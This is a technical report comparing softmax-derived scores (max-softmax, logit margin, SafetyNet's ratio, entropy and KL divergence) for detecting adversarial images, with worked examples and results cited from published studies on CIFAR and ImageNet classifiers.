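# Detecting adversarial inputs from the full softmax output: margin, entropy, Kullback–Leibler and Wasserstein scores compared with max-softmax

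## Softmax outputs, adversarial inputs and the max-softmax baseline

Adversarial detection is the task of recognising inputs that someone has altered to make a machine-learning classifier give a wrong answer. Many detectors need an extra network, extra training or access to the classifier's inner layers. The least demanding detectors need only the probabilities that the classifier already outputs, one for each class. The simplest of these keeps the largest probability and discards the rest. With a thousand classes, it discards 999 probabilities, and a designer has to decide whether they would help to detect an altered input.

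### Logits and softmax

A classifier takes an input, say a photograph, and assigns it to one of K classes ("cat", "lorry", "frog"). A neural-network classifier first computes one raw score per class. These scores, z_1 to z_K, are the logits, and they can be any real numbers. The softmax function then turns them into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K))

The probabilities p_k are all positive and sum to 1. The softmax output is the vector p of all K probabilities. The predicted class is the one with the largest logit, and it also has the largest probability because the exponential preserves order.

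For three classes with logits 2, 1 and 0, the softmax output is (0.665, 0.245, 0.090). Doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0 changes the output to (0.867, 0.117, 0.016). The prediction and the order of the classes stay the same, but the classifier looks much more confident. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attribute much of the overconfidence of neural networks to the fast growth of the exponential function in softmax. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the predicted digit got a probability of 91% on average. So a softmax probability of 0.91 does not mean that the classifier is right 91% of the time, and this report does not assume that it does.

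### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is an ordinary input plus a small change that alters the predicted class. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, a survey by Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), describes an attacker who starts from a clean input x and looks for an x′ such that ‖x′ − x‖ < ε and f(x′) ≠ f(x), where f gives the prediction and the budget ε limits the size of the change. For images, attackers often measure the change by the largest shift in any single colour value, so a budget of 8/255 means that no value moves by more than 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. People hardly notice such a change. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, by Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), reprints the best-known case, in which an attack added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda and a network then classified it as a gibbon with high confidence.

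The standard method for finding such changes is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker computes how each pixel affects the classifier's loss, which is large when the true class gets a low probability. He moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, pulls the image back inside the budget if necessary, and repeats. This almost always works against an undefended network. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) reports a 99.88% success rate for PGD at a budget of 8/255, against a network with 95.32% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes.

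PGD in this form requires full knowledge of the classifier, but not of the detector. Aldahdooh and colleagues distinguish an attacker who does not know that there is a detector from one who knows exactly how it works. An attack designed to account for the detector is called an adaptive attack. A detector that stops only attackers who are unaware of it offers little security.

### From a score to a detector

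A score is any rule that turns the softmax output into a single number. To build a detector from a score, one chooses whether low or high values count as suspicious, computes the score on a set of clean inputs, and picks a threshold that classifies most of them as not suspicious. The detector then flags any input whose score falls on the suspicious side of the threshold.

Suppose a detector scores each input by its largest softmax probability and flags low scores. A designer runs 1,000 clean inputs through the classifier and finds that 50 score below 0.63. If she sets the threshold there, the false positive rate, the share of clean inputs flagged, is 50/1,000, or 5%. If 120 of 200 adversarial inputs then score below 0.63, the true positive rate, the share of adversarial inputs flagged, is 120/200, or 60%. She needs only clean inputs to set the threshold, which is useful because she rarely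 knows what attack to expect.

Whether a 5% false-positive rate is tolerable depends on how rare attacks are. If 100 inputs in 100,000 are adversarial, this detector catches 60 of them and raises 4,995 false alarms.

A stricter threshold lowers both the true positive rate and the false positive rate, so a single pair of rates is a poor way to judge the score itself. Researchers therefore plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold and report the area under that curve, the AUROC. This is the probability that a random adversarial input gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one, with a tie counting as half. Suppose four clean inputs score 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.55, and three adversarial ones score 0.97, 0.70 and 0.40. The adversarial input has the lower, more suspicious score in eight of the twelve possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/12,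 or about 67%. A score that separates the two groups perfectly has an AUROC of 100%, and random guessing gives 50%.

The AUROC depends only on how a score ranks the inputs. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a comparison of detectors on images of plant disease, uses the negative of the largest probability so that high values are suspicious, but this is the same detector with a different sign convention. Two scores that rank all inputs the same way are rank-equivalent, so with matched thresholds they flag exactly the same inputs.

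An AUROC well below 50% means that the score separates the two groups, but in the opposite direction to the one assumed. This happens in practice. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024) tested PGD inputs twice, once assuming they look more uncertain than clean inputs and once assuming they look less uncertain. Reversing the direction is a weak remedy, though. The same paper points out that an attacker could limit how far the uncertainty moves from its original value, which would make the detector useless.

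### The max-softmax baseline

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the score in the example above, which takes the largest entry of the softmax output, p_(1), and treats low values as suspicious. It is known as maximum softmax probability (MSP), or max-softmax for short. The intuition is that a classifier tends to put nearly all the probability on one class when the input is familiar, and gives some of it to other classes when the input is confusing or unfamiliar. The score only has to rank inputs, so its values may all be too high as long as they are lower for the inputs that deserve suspicion.

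Max-softmax generally ranked correct predictions above incorrect ones, even though the incorrect ones often had high probabilities. Hendrycks and Gimpel measured an AUROC of 97% for separating the two on MNIST digits, 93% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on CIFAR-100. The incorrect predictions had average probabilities of 86%, 80% and 66% respectively, so a threshold of 50% would have missed the typical mistake. Similarly, the digit classifier gave random noise a probability of 91%, but the AUROC for separating noise from real digits was still 90% because the real digits scored even higher. The weakest result came from a part-of-speech tagger for newspaper text. Max-softmax barely separated blog posts from newspaper prose, with an AUROC of 61%, and Hendrycks and Gimpel note that the two kinds of text are unusually close.

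Ten years after it was proposed, max-softmax is still the baseline that new scores have to beat, and many do not beat it at catching a classifier's mistakes. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) compared methods from four research communities that had seldom tested against one another, and the plain softmax score performed best overall. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) found that none of its more advanced scores beat the baseline consistently across data sets. In theory, max-softmax is the optimal score for detecting natural errors if the softmax probabilities are the true ones, as Cattelan and Silva (2023) note in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*.

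Softmax probabilities are not the true class probabilities, and the largest one can be a poor guide to a classifier's errors. Cattelan and Silva tested 84 pretrained classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and found several that were highly accurate but whose max-softmax scores were poor at identifying their mistakes. Rescaling each input's logits to a common size and using the largest as the confidence score corrected this. The correction uses the logits, however, and does not show that the smaller softmax probabilities contain useful information.

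### Three tasks for one score

All of that success was on inputs that nobody designed to fool the classifier. Researchers use the same scores for three tasks, which differ in what a detector should flag.

Detection of natural errors means flagging ordinary inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Out-of-distribution detection means flagging inputs of a kind absent from the training data, such as a house number shown to a classifier of animals. Adversarial detection means flagging inputs that an attacker has altered. (Hendrycks and Gimpel left adversarial inputs out of their baseline paper and treated them separately.)

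These demands conflict on particular inputs. Jaeger and colleagues imagine a classifier that tells apes from bears and meets an ape of a breed it never saw in training. If it answers "ape", an error detector should accept the picture, while an out-of-distribution detector may well have to flag it. If the classifier instead mistakes a bear in an ordinary photograph for an ape, the error detector should flag the picture and the out-of-distribution detector should accept it. The usual scoring of out-of-distribution detectors counts accepting the misclassified bear as correct, since it is not an outlier, so a detector that scores better can be worse at catching mistakes. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* therefore warns against using out-of-distribution results as a stand-in for error detection. Rankings also change between the two tasks. In *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for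 Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), max-softmax was the best score tested for detecting misclassified inputs but not for detecting out-of-distribution ones.

Adversarial inputs fit neither description well. A slightly altered photograph of a panda still shows a panda. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020) argues that an input with a small adversarial change should count as in-distribution, and reports that out-of-distribution detectors flagged few PGD inputs at a budget of 1/255. On this view the detectors were right not to flag those inputs, but they would still be a poor defence against them.

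Max-softmax detects natural errors because they cluster where the classifier is unsure. A successful attack on a correctly classified image also causes an error, but an attacker can look for errors elsewhere. Some attacks end with the wrong class at high confidence, which max-softmax can miss.

In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) measured max-softmax on the same fourteen publicly available CIFAR-10 networks, first on natural errors and then on attacked images, so that only the task changed.

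| Task | Inputs to flag | Inputs to pass | AUROC of max-softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural errors | Misclassified CIFAR-10 images | Correctly classified CIFAR-10 images | 92.0% |
| Adversarial inputs | CIFAR-10 images after PGD, budget 2/255 | Clean CIFAR-10 images | 37% |

Max-softmax ranks natural errors well, but it tends to score attacked images above clean ones. With perturbations too small for most people to see, a random attacked image scored higher than a random clean one 63% of the time. The attack targeted only the classifier, and the attacker had no knowledge of any detector.

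A detector's result on one attack is weak evidence of how it will perform on another, even when the classifier, data and score are the same. Lorenz and colleagues tested sixteen detectors, including max-softmax, against several attacks. On CIFAR-10, max-softmax had an AUROC of 86.85% against DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that flips the prediction, and 43.62% against PGD. At the threshold that wrongly flags 5% of clean images, it caught about 60% of the DeepFool inputs and fewer than 1% of the PGD inputs. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, the AUROC against PGD fell to 4.08% for one common network, meaning that attacked images nearly always had a higher maximum softmax probability than clean ones.

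An attacker can also choose when to stop altering the image. In a companion paper, *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) observed that adversarial images are often easy to detect if the attacker stops once the wrong class reaches a probability of about 50%, because the top class probability for clean images is usually higher. They added that an attacker can evade such a check, but this requires a larger change to the image.

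### Three outputs to compare

Three invented softmax outputs, each over ten classes, make the differences between scores concrete:

- A = (0.60, 0.32, then eight entries of 0.01)
- B = (0.60, then nine entries of 0.0444)
- C = (0.99, then nine entries of 0.00111)

The small entries of B and C are rounded; each output sums to 1.

In A, only one other class has a substantial probability, as when a picture could be a cat or a dog but is surely not a lorry. In B, the predicted class also has probability 0.60, but the remaining 0.40 is spread evenly over all the other classes. Max-softmax is 0.60 for both, so no threshold can flag one and pass the other. C has a max-softmax of 0.99, so with the threshold of 0.63 from the earlier example, the detector flags A and B and passes C.

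That decision is correct if C comes from a clean image, but max-softmax has failed if C comes from the end point of a PGD attack. In either case, the other nine classes share only 0.01 of the probability. Since p_(1) fixes this total, any further information the softmax output carries about the input must come from how the 0.01 is divided among the nine classes.

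## The margin between the two most likely classes

Max-softmax, p_(1), is 0.60 for both A and B, but the second-largest probability, p_(2), is 0.32 in A and 0.0444 in B. A score that compares p_(1) with p_(2) measures how close the classifier came to a different answer.

### Difference, ratio and logit margin

There are three common ways to make the comparison:

- The probability margin is the difference p_(1) − p_(2). Low values are suspicious.
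- The ratio is p_(2)/p_(1). It lies between 0 and 1, and high values are suspicious because they mean a near tie.
- The logit margin is the largest logit minus the second largest. Low values are suspicious.

The logit margin is minus the logarithm of the ratio p_(2)/p_(1). All softmax probabilities have the same denominator, which cancels when we divide one by another, so p_(1)/p_(2) is the exponential of the logit margin. Since the logarithm preserves order, the two scores are rank-equivalent once we reverse the direction of one. The formula also lets anyone who sees the softmax output compute the logit margin without access to the logits.

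Unlike the logit margin, the probability margin also depends on the size of the top probability, because it equals p_(1) × (1 − ratio). For example, a ten-class output might have probabilities of 0.30, 0.10 and eight entries of 0.075. Its probability margin is 0.20, below A's 0.28, but its logit margin is log 3, or 1.10, above A's 0.63. This output is therefore more suspicious than A by probability margin but less suspicious by logit margin.

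| Output | Max-softmax | Probability margin | Ratio | Logit margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.533 | 0.63 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.556 | 0.074 | 2.60 |
| C | 0.99 | 0.989 | 0.0011 | 6.79 |

The scores give the same ranking for these three outputs, with A the most suspicious and C the least. A detector that flags logit margins below 1 flags A and passes B. This is not clearly the right decision, and entropy ranks A and B in the opposite order.

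When the classifier is very confident, the probability margin can barely vary. If p_(1) is 0.99, the probability margin must lie between 0.98 and 0.99, however many classes there are. The logit margin can lie anywhere from 4.60 to 6.79 with ten classes, and from 4.60 to 11.50 with a thousand. So with many classes, the logit margin can separate confident outputs that have nearly the same max-softmax score.

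The logit margin has detected natural errors about as well as max-softmax. On their fourteen CIFAR-10 networks, Kalita and Singh measured an AUROC of 92.1% for the margin and 92.0% for max-softmax. The figures were 89.5% and 89.1% for a group of vision transformers, and 87.4% and 87.6% for convolutional networks with a newly trained last layer. None of their data sets had more than ten classes, so these results provide little evidence about problems with hundreds.

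The term "logit margin" has a second meaning in work on training. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, measures the margin from the true class instead of the predicted one. So does *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026), which discusses the margin as a way to choose training images for attack. The two definitions agree when the prediction is correct, but when it is wrong, the margin from the true class is negative, so its sign would reveal every successful attack on a correctly classified image. The true class is unknown at detection time, however, so a detector has to use the margin from the predicted class, which is never negative.

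### Distance to the nearest boundary

A small logit margin suggests that the input lies near a decision boundary, where the prediction changes from one class to another. In most networks the last layer is linear, so we can calculate how near. The earlier layers turn the input into a feature vector h, and the last layer computes the logit for each class k as z_k = w_k · h + b_k, where w_k is the class's weight vector and b_k is its constant.

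Suppose the classifier predicts class i. Its boundary with class j consists of the feature vectors for which z_i = z_j. The difference z_i − z_j shrinks fastest if h moves directly against the vector w_i − w_j, and it then falls by ‖w_i − w_j‖ for each unit of distance. Therefore:

distance from h to the boundary between i and j = (z_i − z_j) / ‖w_i − w_j‖

The distance to the nearest boundary is the smallest of these values over all the other classes j. If every pair of weight vectors is the same distance C apart, the denominator is always C, so the runner-up gives the smallest value and the distance to the nearest boundary is the logit margin divided by C.

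When the classes' weight vectors are not equally spaced, the runner-up's boundary may not be the nearest. Suppose the logits are 5 for cat, 4 for dog and 3 for lorry, and the cat's weight vector lies 0.5 from the dog's and 2.5 from the lorry's. The dog boundary is then 1/0.5 = 2 units away, but the lorry boundary is only 2/2.5 = 0.8. The logit margin uses only the cat and dog logits, so it does not reflect how close the lorry boundary is.

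A related rule holds for the logits of any classifier, whatever its last layer. For the prediction to change, another logit must at least equal the top one. The shortest move that achieves this lowers the top logit by half the margin and raises the runner-up by the same amount, a distance of margin/√2. Kalita and Singh state as a theorem that a change to an input can alter the prediction only if the logit margin is at most √2 times the distance the logits move. The logits must move by at least 0.44 for A, 1.84 for B and 4.80 for C.

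They used the theorem to build a guarantee that needs only the margin of the unaltered image. For each run they took 1,000 unlabeled images, applied six mild alterations such as a two-degree rotation and JPEG compression, and recorded the largest distance each image's logits moved. They used these distances to set a threshold for the logit margin. A new image is certified if its margin is above the threshold, and the probability that an image is certified and still changes class under the same alterations is at most 5%. The highest rate in 84 runs was 0.3%. The classifier was also right on 98.9% of certified images, compared with 82.6% of the others.

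But only 23.2% of images qualified, and only 1.2% did for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. The guarantee also assumes that new images resemble the calibration images and undergo the same mild changes, whereas an attacker chooses changes that move the logits as far as possible.

### Margin consistency

An attacker's budget limits the change to the input, but a distance in feature space does not translate directly into a distance between images. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) asked when the logit margin can stand in for the input margin, which is the size of the smallest change to the input that alters the prediction. An input is non-robust at budget ε if its input margin is at most ε. Comparing the two would identify these inputs perfectly, but nobody can compute the input margin exactly for a deep network in reasonable time.

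A network is margin-consistent if its logit margin and input margin rank inputs in the same order. Ngnawé and colleagues prove that a network is margin-consistent if and only if, for every budget ε, some threshold on the logit margin separates non-robust inputs from robust ones without error.

For the first half of the proof, we set the threshold for any finite set of inputs at the logit margin of the non-robust input with the largest input margin. Every other non-robust input has an input margin no larger than that one's, so by consistency its logit margin is at or below the threshold. Every robust input has a larger input margin, and therefore a logit margin above the threshold.

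For the converse, suppose the network is not consistent. Then some input x₁ is further from the boundary than x₂ but has a logit margin no larger than that of x₂. Choose the input margin of x₂ as the budget. Now x₂ is non-robust and x₁ is robust, but any threshold that flags x₂ also flags x₁. (The proof passes over pairs with exactly equal input margins. Such a pair can violate the definition without spoiling any threshold, so the converse strictly holds only when there are no ties.)

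Whether real networks come close to this condition depends on how fast their logits change. Suppose the logit margin can change by at most L per unit change in the input. The margin is zero at the boundary, so an input with logit margin m is at least m/L away from it. *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) gives a theorem of this kind, in which the ratio of the margin to its local rate of change determines how large a perturbation can be without changing the prediction. If the local rate differs between inputs, the margin alone can rank their distances from the boundary wrongly.

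Ngnawé and colleagues point out that a single limit L for the whole network does not ensure that the logit margin ranks inputs in the same order as the input margin. For example, L = 10 would allow one input to have an input margin of 1 and a logit margin of 5, and another to have an input margin of 2 and a logit margin of 3. They hypothesize that margin consistency arises when the feature layers preserve distances near the boundary, up to a constant factor. In support, they found that the input margin correlated with the distance between the feature vectors of an image and its nearest adversarial version, and that this distance correlated with the logit margin.

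### Tests on adversarially trained networks

Input margins are informative only if they vary enough to distinguish safe inputs from vulnerable ones. In an ordinary network, almost every image is vulnerable. *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity* (2026), which applies margin consistency to microscope slides of lung cancer, states that the input margin has no interpretive value in brittle models without adversarial training. Adversarial training attacks images during training and teaches the network to classify the altered versions correctly. The resulting network withstands attack on some images and fails on others.

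Ngnawé and colleagues tested 19 adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 and 13 on CIFAR-100, most of them from a public collection. They estimated the input margins of all 10,000 test images with an attack called FAB, which searches for the smallest change that alters the prediction, and set no limit on the size of the change. As *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) notes of minimum-distance attacks in general, such a search can overestimate the margin, because it may miss the smallest change, but it cannot underestimate it. To check the estimates, Ngnawé and colleagues compared the share of correctly classified images with an estimated margin above 8/255 with the share that withstood AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, limited to changes of that size. The two shares differed by an average of 1.3 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and 0.48 for CIFAR-100.

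They measured margin consistency with Kendall's rank correlation. This is the share of pairs that two scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so 0.80 means the scores agree on 90% of pairs. Apart from two failures on CIFAR-10, the networks had correlations from 0.68 to 0.85, or up to 0.86 according to the paper's text.

They then used the logit margin to separate vulnerable clean images from robust ones. The false positive rate in the table is the share of robust images that a detector flags as vulnerable when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the vulnerable ones.

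| Networks | Budget | Rank correlation | AUROC | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 17 networks | 8/255 | 0.68–0.82 | 93.0–97.9% | 13–33% |
| CIFAR-100, 13 networks | 8/255 | 0.74–0.85 | 94.4–98.0% | 12–30% |
| ImageNet, 5 networks | 4/255 | 0.63–0.78 | 91.0–96.3% | 25–36% |
| CIFAR-10, network DI0 | 8/255 | 0.28 | 67.5% | 83% |
| CIFAR-10, network XU80 | 8/255 | 0.43 | 83.3% | 83% |

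The logit margin worked about as well with a hundred classes as with ten, and slightly less well with a thousand. This comparison is rough because the ImageNet test used just 1,000 images and a smaller budget. More importantly for the choice of score, the paper gives no max-softmax results on this task, so it shows that the logit margin can find vulnerable images, but not that finding them depends on the second-largest probability.

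Unequal spacing between the weight vectors did little harm. When Ngnawé and colleagues replaced the logit margin with the exact distance to the nearest feature-space boundary, the AUROC on CIFAR-100 changed by less than 0.1 percentage points for every network they compared. The largest gain on CIFAR-10 was for DI0, whose AUROC rose only from 67.5% to 70.8%.

Weak defences do not explain the failures of DI0 and XU80. XU80 classified 63.89% of images correctly under attack, more than all but two of the other CIFAR-10 networks. Both networks came from training methods that directly enlarge input margins, though Ngnawé and colleagues do not claim that this caused the failures. They recovered much of the lost detection performance by training a small extra network on 5,000 images to estimate the input margin from the feature vector, which raised the AUROC to 88.5% for DI0 and 93.7% for XU80. The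 feature vectors evidently contained information about the input margin that the logit margin had lost, but a detector that uses them needs more than the softmax output.

For consistent networks, the logit margin also saves computation. Attacking a random 500 of the 10,000 test images is enough to find a suitable threshold. Counting the correctly classified images with margins above that threshold then gives a good estimate of accuracy under attack for the whole set.

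### Vulnerable inputs and attacked inputs

The detector in these tests flags clean images that an attacker could exploit. Ngnawé and colleagues stress that this is a different task from finding images an attacker has already altered, and that a good result on one does not imply a good result on the other. A photograph of a cat that lies close to the dog boundary is vulnerable even if no one has altered it, while an altered photograph may lie far past the boundary and look secure.

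In an appendix they examined the altered images that FAB had produced while estimating the input margins. These images had very small logit margins. For one CIFAR-10 network, 99% of them had a margin of 0.01 or less, while the threshold that caught 95% of vulnerable clean images was 1.20. The two figures were closest for another network, at 1.32 and 2.02. For every network they list, the threshold would flag at least 99% of these altered images.

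This is an easy test for a margin score because FAB searches for the closest point at which the prediction changes, where the top two classes are nearly tied. An attacker who continues until the wrong class has a probability of 0.99 gets a logit margin of at least 4.60, far above the threshold of 1.20. Adversarial training makes such a margin harder to reach with a small perturbation, but Ngnawé and colleagues leave purpose-built attacks to future research.

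The threshold also flags too many clean images to be useful for detecting attacks. The network with the threshold of 1.20 classifies 80.24% of clean images correctly, but only 51.06% under attack. At least 29% of clean images are therefore vulnerable, and a detector that flags 95% of those must flag more than a quarter of all clean images.

On an ordinary network, an attack that pushes an input past the decision boundary defeats both the margin and max-softmax. Kalita and Singh compared both with a consistency score, which applies the same six mild changes to each image and checks whether the prediction and its probability stay stable. Against PGD at a budget of 8/255, max-softmax had an AUROC of 2.3% and the consistency score 73%. The consistency score beat max-softmax and the logit margin in all 42 runs at each of three budgets. An adaptive attacker could lower its AUROC to 9% at a budget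 of 4/255, but only 6% of those attacks still changed the prediction. The consistency score uses seven softmax outputs per image instead of one, so its advantage comes from information about the input that the original output does not contain.

Larger margins on clean images can help a detector because they leave more space between ordinary inputs and those near the decision boundary. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) reports that adversarial training of a CIFAR-10 network enlarged these margins and let the paper's detectors catch more attacks at the same false-alarm rate. Training on images with added random noise also helped.

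### SafetyNet's confidence ratio

*SafetyNet* (Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth, 2017) described an early detector that combined two checks. It used the ratio to catch attacks that stop near the boundary, and a detector trained on the pattern of activity in the classifier's late layers to catch the rest. Lu and colleagues noticed that attacks which made the wrong class very probable tended to produce abnormal patterns, so the activity detector caught them easily. Attacks such as DeepFool, which barely cross the boundary, were harder to detect from the activity but left the classifier with low confidence.

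To catch these, Lu and colleagues added a rule based on the ratio p_(2)/p_(1), which they call "classification confidence" even though a high value means low confidence. In their example, an image with probabilities of 60% for dog and 15% for cat has a ratio of 0.25. The system rejects an image if the ratio is above 0.25 on CIFAR-10 or above 0.5 on ImageNet, which is the same as rejecting logit margins below 1.39 and 0.69, respectively. Both rules would reject A, whose ratio is 0.533, and pass B and C.

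The following figures are for ImageNet, with attacks designed to fool the classifier and the activity detector at once. The L0 attack aims to change few pixels, the L2 attack limits the overall size of the change, and the fast sign attack shifts every pixel by the same amount.

| Images | Mean top probability | Mean ratio | Rejected by the ratio rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 81.55% | 0.15 | 10.98% |
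| L0 attack | 76.80% | 0.17 | 14.26% |
| L2 attack | 41.25% | 0.43 | 43.89% |
| Fast sign attack | 40.64% | 0.49 | 49.55% |
| DeepFool | 43.93% | 0.77 | 95.51% |

The DeepFool images had a higher mean top probability than the L2 or fast sign images, so max-softmax would on average have treated them as less suspicious. But their top two classes were much closer together, and the ratio rule rejected about twice as many of them. With a thousand classes, when the top probability is about 0.4, the second can be nearly as high or much lower, and the ratio separates the two cases. These are averages over images, and Lu and colleagues do not report how many attacks a max-softmax threshold would have rejected.

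Adding the ratio rule cut the share of DeepFool attacks that fooled the classifier and escaped detection from 45.26% to 2.32%. For L0 attacks, the share fell only slightly, from 25.15% to 23.19%. The attacks targeted the classifier and the activity detector, and Lu and colleagues describe no attempt to lower the ratio as well.

An attack can often produce a low ratio without targeting it. Lu and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 tests, this time pairing the ratio rule with a small detection network from earlier work that was easier to fool at high confidence. The L0 and L2 attacks had mean ratios of 0.03 and 0.04, below the 0.05 of clean images. The rule rejected 3.98% and 5.50% of these attacks, compared with 7.22% of clean images.

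## Entropy, KL divergence from uniform and the Gini index

The margin scores use only the two largest probabilities. In A, eight classes have a probability of 0.01 each, and the margin would be the same if one of them had 0.08 and the other seven had zero. Entropy and the Gini index use all K probabilities and measure how widely the classifier spreads them. Both are higher for B than for A, and a higher value counts as more suspicious, whereas the margin scores rank A as more suspicious.

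### Entropy

The entropy of the softmax output is

H(p) = −(p_1 log p_1 + p_2 log p_2 + … + p_K log p_K)

The logarithms are natural, so entropy is measured in nats. Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log K, when each of the K classes has probability 1/K. That maximum is 2.30 for ten classes and 6.91 for a thousand.

In A, the top class contributes 0.31 to the entropy, the runner-up 0.36 and the eight unlikely classes together 0.37, for a total of 1.04. Those eight classes hold 8% of the probability but contribute 35% of the entropy. In B, the other nine classes contribute 1.25 of a total of 1.55. The entropy of C is only 0.08.

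Some papers use the distance from the uniform distribution instead. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a distribution p is from a reference distribution q:

KL(p‖q) = p_1 log(p_1/q_1) + … + p_K log(p_K/q_K)

It is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. Let the reference be the uniform distribution u, which gives each class 1/K. Dividing by 1/K is the same as multiplying by K, so each term becomes p_k log K + p_k log p_k. The probabilities sum to 1, so the first parts add up to log K and the second parts to −H(p):

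KL(p‖u) = log K − H(p)

The divergence is 1.26 for A and 0.75 for B. For a given classifier log K is a constant, so flagging outputs close to uniform is the same as flagging outputs with high entropy. A paper that tests KL divergence from uniform in this direction has tested entropy under another name. (A different reference, such as the typical output for the predicted class, gives a different score.)

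The same quantity also appears in defences that do not detect adversarial inputs. Wiyatno and colleagues describe one that retrieves the images most similar to the input from a large database, classifies them, and takes a vote among the predictions. One version weights each vote by log K − H(p). Another weights it by the gaps between the top probability and each of the next twenty, which made the defence more robust than the entropy weights did.

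### Hendrycks and Gimpel's test

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed using KL divergence from uniform to detect adversarial images, particularly those from attacks that stop once the wrong class reaches a probability of about 50%.

With ten classes, the gap in divergence between such images and clean ones is large. An image with a top probability of 0.50 has a divergence of at most 1.61, when one other class has the remaining half, and only 0.51 when the other nine classes share that half equally. A clean image with a top probability of 0.99 has a divergence of at least 2.22. A threshold of 2 would therefore separate the two images however the attack divided the remaining probability.

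An attacker can aim for a typical divergence as well as a wrong answer, and Hendrycks and Gimpel measured how much harder this makes the attack. They calculated the mean and standard deviation, σ, of KL(p‖u) on correctly classified CIFAR-10 test images. They then built adversarial images in steps of 1/255, with a small penalty on the size of the change. To keep the divergence within a radius r of the clean mean, they added to the attack's loss a logarithmic barrier, which grows without limit near the edge of the allowed range. An attempt succeeded if, within 1,000 steps, it produced an adversarial image with a typical divergence.

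The distortions below are for pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The ℓ1 distortion is the sum of the absolute changes in all the values, the ℓ2 is the Euclidean length of the change, and the ℓ∞ is the largest absolute change in any one value.

| Allowed distance from the clean mean | Success | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 23.4 | 0.43 | 0.081 |
| σ | 83% | 32.3 | 1.38 | 0.103 |
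| σ/2 | 63% | 30.9 | 1.08 | 0.101 |
| σ/4 | 70% | 44.2 | 2.82 | 0.153 |

Requiring a typical divergence cut the success rate from 100% to between 63% and 83% and raised the ℓ2 distortion to between 2.5 and 6.6 times its original size. Success fell to 63% at σ/2 but rose again at σ/4, although the tighter limit makes the attacker's task strictly harder. The ℓ2 distortion also fell at σ/2, then more than doubled at σ/4. The appendix gives no sample size or error estimates, so the order of the three constrained rows may be partly noise.

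The experiment shows how much more one particular attack had to change images to evade detection, but that attack made larger changes than necessary. Even without a constraint, it changed some colour value by 0.081, or about 21 on the scale from 0 to 255. In Kalita and Singh's tests, PGD changed no value by more than 2 on that scale and still tended to produce a higher top probability than clean images have. An attacker using PGD may therefore not need larger changes to get a confident output.

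The appendix also gives no AUROC for the softmax detector. The paper reports AUROCs only for its other two methods, one based on the image's principal components and the other on how well a second network can reconstruct the image. Since attackers can evade any single detector, Hendrycks and Gimpel recommend combining several.

According to Wiyatno and colleagues, the method seems to suit only attacks that stop as soon as the prediction changes. They also call for tests on ImageNet, where softmax outputs tend to be less confident because the dataset has so many classes. A clean image with a modest top probability and the rest spread over many classes could also have high entropy, which would make it harder to distinguish from such an attack.

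### The reverse divergence

KL divergence is not symmetric, and exchanging p and u gives a score that is not equivalent to entropy:

KL(u‖p) = −(log p_1 + … + log p_K)/K − log K

The logarithm of a softmax probability is log p_k = z_k − log-sum-exp(z), where log-sum-exp(z) is the logarithm of exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K). Averaging over the classes gives the form that *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Calibration of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) derives:

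KL(u‖p) = log-sum-exp(z) − mean(z) − log K

It is 1.55 for A, 0.55 for B and 3.82 for C. Low values are suspicious, so B is again the most suspicious and C the least.

The least likely classes dominate KL(u‖p) because it gives every logarithm the same weight, 1/K, and log p_k falls without limit as p_k approaches zero. In A, the eight unlikely classes account for 96% of the sum of logarithms. KL(p‖u) instead multiplies each logarithm by the class's own probability, so a class with almost no probability adds almost nothing.

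Suppose one of those eight fell from 0.01 to one in a million and the difference were added to the top class. The entropy would fall only from 1.04 to 0.99, but KL(u‖p) would jump from 1.55 to 2.47. When the classifier is confident, log-sum-exp(z) is close to the largest logit, so KL(u‖p) is roughly the gap between the largest logit and the average one. With a thousand classes, that average depends almost entirely on classes with almost no predicted probability.

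The two directions can therefore rank outputs differently. Suppose an output splits nearly all its probability 0.6 to 0.4 between two classes and gives each of the other eight 10⁻⁸. Its KL(p‖u) is 1.63, compared with 2.22 for C, so it is more suspicious than C by entropy. Its KL(u‖p) is 12.58, compared with 3.82 for C, so it is less suspicious than C by the reverse divergence, even though its top two probabilities are close.

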